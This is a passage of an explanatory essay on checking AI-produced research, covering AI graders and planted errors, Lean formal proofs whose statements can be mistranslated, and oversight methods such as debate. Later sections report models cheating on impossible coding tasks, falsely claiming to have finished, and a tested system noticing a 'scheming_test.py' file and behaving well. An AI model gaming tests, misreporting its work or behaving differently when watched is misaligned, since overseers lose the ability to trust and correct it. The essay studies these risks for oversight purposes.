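In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and also submitted clean copies. The errors ranged from wrong signs to contradictions between the abstract and the results. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, often by deleting something important, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave two AI graders research claims along with the evidence for them. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one flaw planted in a finding, result or conclusion. The flawed papers came from Dycke and Gurevych's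 *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), which tested the AI reviewers of the time.

| Source and material | Grader | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 3% of comments on clean papers |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 81% | 13% of comments on clean papers |
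| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71% | Not measured |
| *From Prose to Properties*, research claims | Two AI graders | 63% and 66% | 0 of 19 sound cases |
| *ProReviewer*, research logic | ProReviewer, a small model | 27% | Not given |
| *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, definitions | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 96% | 84% of correct definitions |
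| Same definitions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 25% of correct definitions |

GPT-5.2 has the highest detection rate in the table but is probably the least useful grader. If 1 in 10 definitions were wrong, only about 11% of the definitions GPT-5.2 rejects would actually be wrong, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The false-alarm figures from Zubeldia and colleagues look much better, partly because they measure the share of a grader's comments that were false, whereas the figures for definitions measure the share of correct items that a grader rejected. GPT-5.5 made 9 false criticisms of the 15 clean machine-learning papers, so up to 60% of those papers could have received one. The zero in the *From Prose to Properties* row is encouraging, but with only 19 sound cases, the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

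When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask Gemini 3.1 Pro for a referee report, it found 11% to 12% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it found 37% in astrophysics and 51% in machine learning.

The report on Ms A was a harder target than most of these errors. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that are objective and in a specific place, and left out missing controls and questions of interpretation. The detection rate was lowest for research logic, where the graders' failures included mistaking the direction of causation. That result comes from a small model, but a much larger one that used other reviewing methods found at most 21%. Litvak's graders together found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven that they missed were omissions. In one, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no grader flagged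 its absence.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters checked 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and found that 34% didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences.

Critics also make confident mistakes. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked proposed answers to geometry problems without seeing the working. About a fifth of its high-confidence refutations were wrong.

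### Will stronger models solve the problem?

There is a good case that AI graders will solve much of this problem. Grading requires knowledge of the subject, and models' knowledge has improved quickly. After Ansari and colleagues corrected the physics test CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol answered 87.5% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with a published score of 32% on the original set. The choice of model also made a large difference in the planted-error tests, where GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% with the same one-sentence prompt. A model that always works out the 2% correctly should rarely approve Ms A's treatment, if its instructions let it use its knowledge.

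Using a stronger model as the grader can't make up for missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared graders from three model tiers. Without the source document, their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%, and the best tier barely beat the worst. With the document, every grader reached at least 77%.

The harder problem is that the grader may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models from one family share training data and gaps in knowledge, so a GPT grader may give high marks to a clinical text with an error that GPT models typically overlook. Shared errors could become harder to notice as models improve. If a model checks its own work before answering, the errors that remain are mostly ones it can't detect, and a grader with the same training is likely to miss them too.

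Using several graders helps less than their number suggests. If every pair of graders has the same correlation ρ between their errors, n graders provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI graders, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and the nine graders were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Adding more graders with the same average correlation, ρ, can't raise the equivalent number of independent graders above 1/ρ, which is about 4.8 in the first study and 2.6 in the second.

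Using more capable models as graders doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for grading made correlated errors. The correlation remained when the researchers switched to each company's more capable models.

These studies measure overlap between graders, which is only indirect evidence of overlap between a grader and an author. Mao and colleagues' graders were more accurate on model-written solutions than on students' work. For the model-written solutions, 13% of Gemini's scores were off by at least 2 points, compared with 29% for the students' answers. But small models wrote those solutions, so a leading model could probably spot their mistakes easily. The result might not hold when the author is as capable as the grader.

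Different models also miss partly different errors. The general-purpose models in Litvak's study found 91 errors together, 20 more than the best one found alone. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared two leading models and a group of cheaper ones. Of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged, only 32% were flagged by all of them. A clinic that uses one company's model to write reports would be better off using another company's to grade them.

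When graders disagree, that is a useful warning, but graders can agree and still be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models share a mistake and apply it consistently, there is no contradiction to detect. Two models that both commit the inverse fallacy will agree about Ms A, and a debate between them would start from the same false premise.

Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers with trusted verdicts to find the mistakes that graders share. For the clinic, a statistician could prepare reports whose figures are all right but whose advice is wrong, along with sound reports to measure false alarms. If every grader approves the original report on Ms A, their agreement about the next patient's report is very weak evidence that they are right.

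## Can a result be wrong when every step has been checked?

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on a grader's judgement. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests every step. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that Lean, a popular proof checker, translates a proof down to the basic axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows.

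A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest way to check a text part by part. Unlike claim-by-claim graders, it also checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean would reject an attempt to derive "Ms A is probably ill" from the four true lines about her. But a proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong statement.

### What Lean guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions, assumptions and axioms. Lean's kernel, the part that checks this, is small enough for experts to examine closely. It can still have bugs, including one found in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, so people check proofs of important results with several kernels written by different programmers.

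The axioms also need checking, because an author could declare the hardest step of a proof as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) includes Lean proofs of nine results that a model found for open conjectures, and uses this command to confirm that the proofs rest only on the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library.

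Assumptions are easier to overlook. If at least a third of the people tested are ill, a positive result on Ms A's test means at least a 90% chance of illness. This is a true theorem, and Lean would accept a proof of it. It doesn't apply to Ms A, because only 1 in 1,000 people like her is ill, but a report could still cite "a computer-verified theorem" in support of treating her.

*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguishes translating a question into a formal statement from producing a formal proof of that statement. Lean checks the proof, but someone still has to judge whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

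### A sorting program that returns nothing

The same problem arises in programming. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, programmers have used tools like Lean to verify compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries. They prove that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do.

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. An AI system writes a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and a proof checker will confirm this for every possible input.

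The obvious repair is to specify the contents of the output, but it takes some care to specify them fully. The table shows what could still go wrong with the input 3, 1, 3, 2.

| Specification | A bad program that meets it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns nothing | Empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, and contains the same numbers as the input | Drops repeated numbers | 1, 2, 3 |
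| In order, and contains each number exactly as often as the input | None | 1, 2, 3, 3 |

The last specification is complete for plain numbers, but it might not be for a clinic that sorts patients by urgency and wants equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival. A program could put the latest arrival first in each urgency group and still meet the specification. No proof checker can supply that condition, because it comes from what the clinic wants.

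An empty list passes the first specification for much the same reason that an answer with one safe claim has 100% factual precision.

### Which mistranslations get through

Buzzard gives an example of a bad translation in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write the theorem for Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

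Lean will accept this as a statement, but nobody will be able to prove it. So requiring a proof offers some protection against translations that are too strong, because these are often false. Translations that are too weak are more dangerous because they may be true and easy to prove, like the theorem about the empty list.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, gives a 43.1-million-line proof of the classification, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that the proof succeeded. A wrong entry in the catalogue would probably make the theorem false. This argument works less well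 for a mistake that weakens the theorem, such as a definition of "simple group" that accidentally leaves out the difficult cases.

Bad translations are common even in material people have used for years. In 2025, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a standard collection of 488 competition problems with Lean versions. They found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half of the problems, some of which made the formal version easier.

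In another test, one model translated a problem and another proved it, with credit only if the proof answered the original question. The reported success rates were 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would give about 67% overall if the two were independent. The actual overall rate was around 40%, and it rose to 70% after the reviewers corrected the collection.

The "more than half" figure includes simplifications as well as outright errors. In another 2025 study, which introduced the ConsistencyCheck test, experts compared 859 formal statements with their originals and found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the formal statements that people had written. These figures come from competition and textbook problems, which current models may well translate better than the people who compiled the collections.

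In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

OpenAI didn't claim otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it released some unfinished code. Still, it would be true to say that the paper on Lech's conjecture "comes with Lean code that compiles", and most readers would draw the wrong conclusion from that.

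### An easier reading of Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In Problem 124, one picks some bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and adds up distinct powers of each. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is such a sum, given a condition on the bases.

Much depends on whether 1 counts as a power, since any base raised to the power 0 is 1. With 1 allowed, 17 is 16 + 1. Without it, the available numbers up to 17 are 3, 4, 7, 9 and 16, and no combination of them adds up to 17.

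In 1996, Erdős and three co-authors asked the harder question of whether the sums still cover all large numbers no matter how many of the smallest powers one excludes, provided the bases have no common factor. Erdős later restated the problem without the condition on the bases, and the website used his later wording.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the formal version to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, which found a proof that Lean accepted. The proof correctly answered the question on the website. Mathematicians soon noticed that the wording had made the problem much easier, and that the answer followed from a known result, Brown's criterion. The proof did not address the harder question from 1996.

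Aristotle hadn't exploited a bad translation, because the formal statement matched the website. The gap was between two informal versions of the problem, so a reviewer who compared the Lean code with the website would have found nothing wrong. Finding the gap required going back to the older paper. (The proof was still useful, since nobody had noticed that the later version was easy.)

A similar dispute followed a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether their solutions can break down. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, The New York Times reported OpenAI's announcement that it had solved this problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the proof, which has about 230,000 lines of Lean, covers equations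 with an outside force acting on the fluid. Mathematicians expect this version to be much easier and find it less interesting.

The official wording of the prize problem allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown, so here too the written question differs from the one most people had in mind. Critics also disputed whether OpenAI's formal statement captured the informal one. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted an AI-assisted proof for the equations without a force, along with 600,000 lines of Lean, though he didn't release the numerical part of the argument.

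### Informal proofs that persuade and fail

Formal checking is stronger than these cases can make it look. The alternative is usually a proof in ordinary prose, and AI systems can write prose proofs that are convincing but wrong.

In 2025, Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi introduced the Gödel Test, a test of whether a model can prove simple conjectures that nobody has proved. They gave GPT-5 five problems in combinatorial optimisation, with one or two background papers for each. Its solutions to the three easier problems were nearly correct, and one of them refuted Feldman and Karbasi's conjecture by deriving a different guarantee. It failed on the other two. Its failed proofs could look plausible at first, and only a detailed reading revealed the flaws.

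GPT-5 is an old model now, but the difficulty remains. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions they had kept private. OpenAI claimed to have solved six (Anthropic, 2026), but later accepted that one of those proofs was wrong. A sign error has also led OpenAI to retract three of the manuscripts it released in October without Lean code.

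Many informal AI proofs are correct. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that goes back to a question Erdős asked in 1946. Prominent mathematicians verified that proof and wrote a companion paper, but few results get that much attention.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how formal checking exposed a gap in a proof. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer reasoned that long proofs of this claim nearly always contain an error. Rather than look for it, the reviewer suggested that Fukui formalise the argument in Lean, which he did with AI coding agents. Lean accepted every step until the last, which forced him to write down a claim that his manuscript had passed over. Once he saw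 the claim on its own, he realised that he had never proved it.

Specialists make such mistakes too. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of its theorems and had to use a different argument.

### What experts did after the machine check

In October 2026, OpenAI approached five mathematicians and physicists with a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result settles half of another Millennium Prize problem.

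In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account. The five already had a Lean proof, so they didn't need to search for a bad step.

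Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that this check had found the formal theorem initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. An existence theorem proves only that some object has the stated properties. If too few properties are stated, the wrong object can satisfy them all, as the empty list satisfied the first specification. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them all. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction relied, which is not something proof checkers test.

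The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, needed much less of this work. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, written with Claude, as a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its library had certified both the statement and the proof. According to Fukui, they were this fast partly because the library already contained a statement of the hypothesis. People with no stake in Alpöge's proof had written it years earlier, so the reviewers only had to confirm that he had proved that statement.

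By 25 November, experts had rewritten the proof in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its previous length, and people had begun to write explanations for human readers.

### A correct theorem that is easy to misread

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. The hypothesis said that for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a less important factor, it is

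2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

Apart from a constant hidden by the symbol O, the fraction log log n / √(log n) takes the place of c. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2^100, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. The fraction eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false.

It falls so slowly that the theorem makes no practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own settings to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the method stops trying every possibility. For the version that achieves the stated running time, the puzzle needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (conditions). The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. "A computer-checked proof shows that 3-SAT doesn't need exponential time" is true, but a reader who concludes that computers can now solve these puzzles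 faster is applying the theorem far outside its range. The paper didn't give the threshold, and Lean could check the proof without it.

Szeider also checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it gives a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem. This mismatch doesn't affect the refutation, because the weaker limit still grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c. A reviewer needs to know the subject to see that this mismatch doesn't matter and that the one in the Yang–Mills theorem did.

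A different translation question is whether the printed proof in Anthropic's paper matches the Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper's acknowledgement that AI models compared the two. Copies of one model can miss the same errors, so their comparison is weak evidence of a match. A mismatch wouldn't make the Lean theorem false, but people who study the printed proof might learn a wrong reason for a true result.

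Simpler proofs reduce that risk, because a reader who can follow one no longer has to take the result on trust. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted one within days, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Both gave up the best possible running time to make the argument easier to follow. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported on a simpler refutation.

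### What is left for the reviewer

Formal checking replaces the part of reviewing that people do worst. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the journal's referees were reportedly only "99% certain" of it and couldn't check all the computations. Hales and his collaborators finished a formal proof in 2014. A reviewer doesn't need to look for sign errors or missing cases in such a proof, however long it is.

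Running the check can still take effort. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. In 2025, Jason Rute and other Lean users discussed simpler safeguards for claimed solutions to open problems. Rute (2025) described one proposal in which each problem would have its own standard file, so that anyone could see at once whether a claimed solution compiled, changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms.

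The reviewer still has to check the statement first. For the Riemann hypothesis, other people had already done most of that work, but stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The reviewer also has to look up where an informal question came from, as Erdős problem 124 showed, and work out where the theorem applies.

Checking a proof is different from understanding why the theorem is true. According to Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team used Lean to check a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, and even simplified it, "without fully understanding" it. Alpöge released no ordinary paper on the Riemann hypothesis because he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his own proof.

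In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that this makes mass-produced proofs nearly worthless. They say mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and 722 manuscripts at once use up scarce attention. Their argument has some force for obscure results that nobody may ever read, but it doesn't fit the refutation of ETH well, because experts simplified and explained that proof within weeks. They also underrate formal proofs. Even before anyone understands a formal proof, it gives mathematicians good reason to believe they won't waste their effort trying to understand a false theorem.

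All of this requires a precise statement to check. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), a physics paper with its own Lean verification, warns that much more can go wrong in physics than a faulty deduction. The assumptions may not describe the world, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

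## What do these errors mean for human oversight of AI research?

A proof checker needs a precise statement, and many research questions don't have one. For example, no theorem establishes that an AI system is safe to release, so people have to judge its safety from many experiments. AI systems now do much of the work on those experiments. One response is to divide a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones that a person can make.

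### Dividing a hard judgement

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model, the author, submits a large change to a program, and another, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic says a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The author traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, which relies on a third-party code library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to check the version.

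If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one, because 2^20 is about a million. In principle, a person could use this process to judge an argument far too long to read.

Debate could also expose the bad advice about Ms A. One model would recommend treatment, the other would object that she is probably healthy, and the dispute would narrow to how many of the 5,094 people with a positive result are ill. A claim-by-claim grader needs that question on its list, but a critic in a debate can raise it at any time if it knows enough to do so.

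In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of it for still harder questions.

Recursive reward modelling divides the work of evaluating answers between people and AI assistants. A reward model learns from people's ratings to score answers in their place during training. When answers become too hard for people to rate alone, assistants already trained on easier tasks help. For a research report, one assistant might check the statistics and another might summarise earlier studies. The person uses the assistants' findings to rate the report, and the ratings train the next assistant.

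Experiments on debate have mostly used short questions with known answers. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with neither the story nor a debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Someone reviewing a research report is closer to that situation.

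In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues used games between models to estimate how well weaker systems could oversee stronger ones. They considered a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about 9%. Even with the best chain of intermediate overseers, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and 10% when the task was to catch malicious code. Much of the other recent work is theoretical. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

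### A false step that nobody can find

Debate works only if an honest critic can find the false step. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how this can fail because of the obfuscated-arguments problem, which had already come up in experiments.

The standard example uses prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no publicly known fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debate might go like this:

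1. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.
2. The honest debater knows from the quick test that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one, so it has to guess.
3. The dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater guesses again.

The honest debater has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing right in each round, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right in all three. If it guesses wrong, the judge checks a true claim and rules for the dishonest debater.

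Reviewers of research can be in the same position. The journal reviewer who doubted Fukui's proof about magic squares had good reason to think it contained an error but didn't point to one. That reviewer might well have lost a debate that ends with a single disputed step.

One solution is to make the author write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. An honest critic can then win without solving an impossible problem. But in the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which gives up most of the saved work that made debate attractive.

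Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, prover-estimator debate, lets the critic, called the estimator, say how likely an error is without saying where it is. The prover splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if it gets the direction right, and the reward is bigger the further off the estimator was. The debate continues with that subclaim until the last round, which human judgement decides.

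Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The overall argument therefore fails, even though the estimator hasn't located the error. When the prover picks a subclaim, it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator's 90% will be only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the estimator will probably be off by only about one point, so the prover gains very little from hiding it.

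This protection has a price. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. With 60 studies, 40 are in favour and 20 against, so the majority disappears if 10 of the favourable studies are wrong. If those 10 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right has a ρ of 100. If each step had a 1% chance of error and no two errors ever occurred together, one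 step would always be wrong and the argument would always fail.

The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, that is only 1/4,096, which could be a weak signal to train on. The formula for the estimator's work also includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so each round has to split the argument into just a few parts.

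If the prover can't find a stable version of a sound argument, the method rejects the argument. This is a reasonable way to fail when deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but the method could reject some good research. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, and an earlier version defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

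A judge can also reach the correct verdict and still come away from the debate with an inaccurate picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can keep winning while selecting and framing true claims to influence what the judge learns about something else.

### Research that reviewers can't mark reliably

Checking each step for errors won't catch a mistake in how sound steps were combined. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI safety research could go wrong in this way. Irving is a co-author.

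Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI does much of the research on whether the next generation is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They assume that the AIs doing this research aren't sabotaging it, so their argument is about honest mistakes.

Their argument begins with the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and a fuzzy task doesn't. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can easily tell whether there is one in a photograph. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is also systematically flawed.

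Safety research contains at least two such tasks. One is to judge how much you can learn about something from an indirect measurement of it. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in charge of something dangerous to see whether it misbehaves, so they test weaker models or use artificial situations, then judge whether the results carry over. The other task is to combine many uncertain results into one estimate.

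Bowkis and colleagues support the claim about flawed judgement with an example from the history of science. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The example is weaker than it looks because the other known waves did need a medium, so the aether was a reasonable guess. It still shows that a whole field can share a wrong assumption for decades.

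The diagnosis problems are better evidence of flawed judgement. If physicians' errors were random, averaging their answers would remove most of them, but the most common answer to one problem was 95% when the correct answer was 2%. Anyone can at least check that answer by arithmetic. It is plausible that safety researchers also share mistakes of this kind, but nobody has measured how often.

### What training for approval does to errors

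Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. This follows almost by definition, but it is easy to overstate the consequences.

Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it.

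| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 100 | 82 |

Reviewers now catch 18% of the errors instead of 50%, so a clean review is much weaker evidence that the work is sound. But fewer errors get past reviewers than before. Approval training would make the research worse only if it created new errors that look convincing, or if people relied on the research more because it looks better.

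Some evidence suggests that training can create convincing errors. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and then had people judge the models' answers. The models became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 points for programming. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, so the effect could be much smaller in a careful research review.

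Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These figures show that models sometimes fake success, but they don't measure how often models produce errors that experts would miss, because a reviewer who knows the task is impossible will catch every case.

AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The system under test could read the file name and behave well. The code might be correct, and a person checking it line by line could easily overlook the file name.

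### Ten studies that share an assumption

The last step concerns evidence that looks independent but isn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe. If the ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe before anyone studies it. Each study passes a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. All ten studies pass the system. If they are independent, the odds that it is unsafe are:

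(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.3 / 0.9)^10 ≈ 0.0000019

The risk is about 2 in a million.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system can't tell when it is being tested, and there is a 20% chance that this is false. If it is false, the system behaves well in every study, so each study passes it with probability 0.9 whether or not it is safe. An unsafe system can then pass all ten studies in two ways, by luck or because the assumption fails:

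P(ten passes | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.3^10 + 0.2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.070

P(ten passes | safe) = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

P(unsafe | ten passes) = (0.1 × 0.070) / (0.1 × 0.070 + 0.9 × 0.349) ≈ 0.022

The risk is about 2.2%, more than 11,000 times as high as before. All ten papers could report their results accurately and score 100% for factual precision, but it would still be a mistake to treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

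| Studies passed | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 20% chance that the shared assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.41% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.046% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 2.2% |

In the last column, nearly all the reduction in risk comes from the first five studies. The risk never falls below about 2.17%, however many more studies of this kind the system passes. One further pass in an equally accurate study that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce the risk from 2.2% to 0.7%. If checking the assumption reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the original ten passes would leave a risk of about 0.6%.

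The 20% is made up, and the example assumes that a failure makes unsafe systems look safe. A shared flaw could also make safe systems look unsafe, making the combined evidence too pessimistic. Still, AI systems can produce studies much faster than new kinds of evidence, so many favourable results could be very misleading.

Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse with AI researchers because copies of one model share training data and internal parameters. The correlated errors among AI graders support this concern, although grading answers is a different task from designing experiments.

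One remedy is to draw a diagram of which conclusions depend on which assumptions, with a probability for each link. Engineers already do this when they argue that a complex system is safe. This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. Another remedy is to have an AI system choose a few key papers for people to read closely, but people then have to trust its choice.

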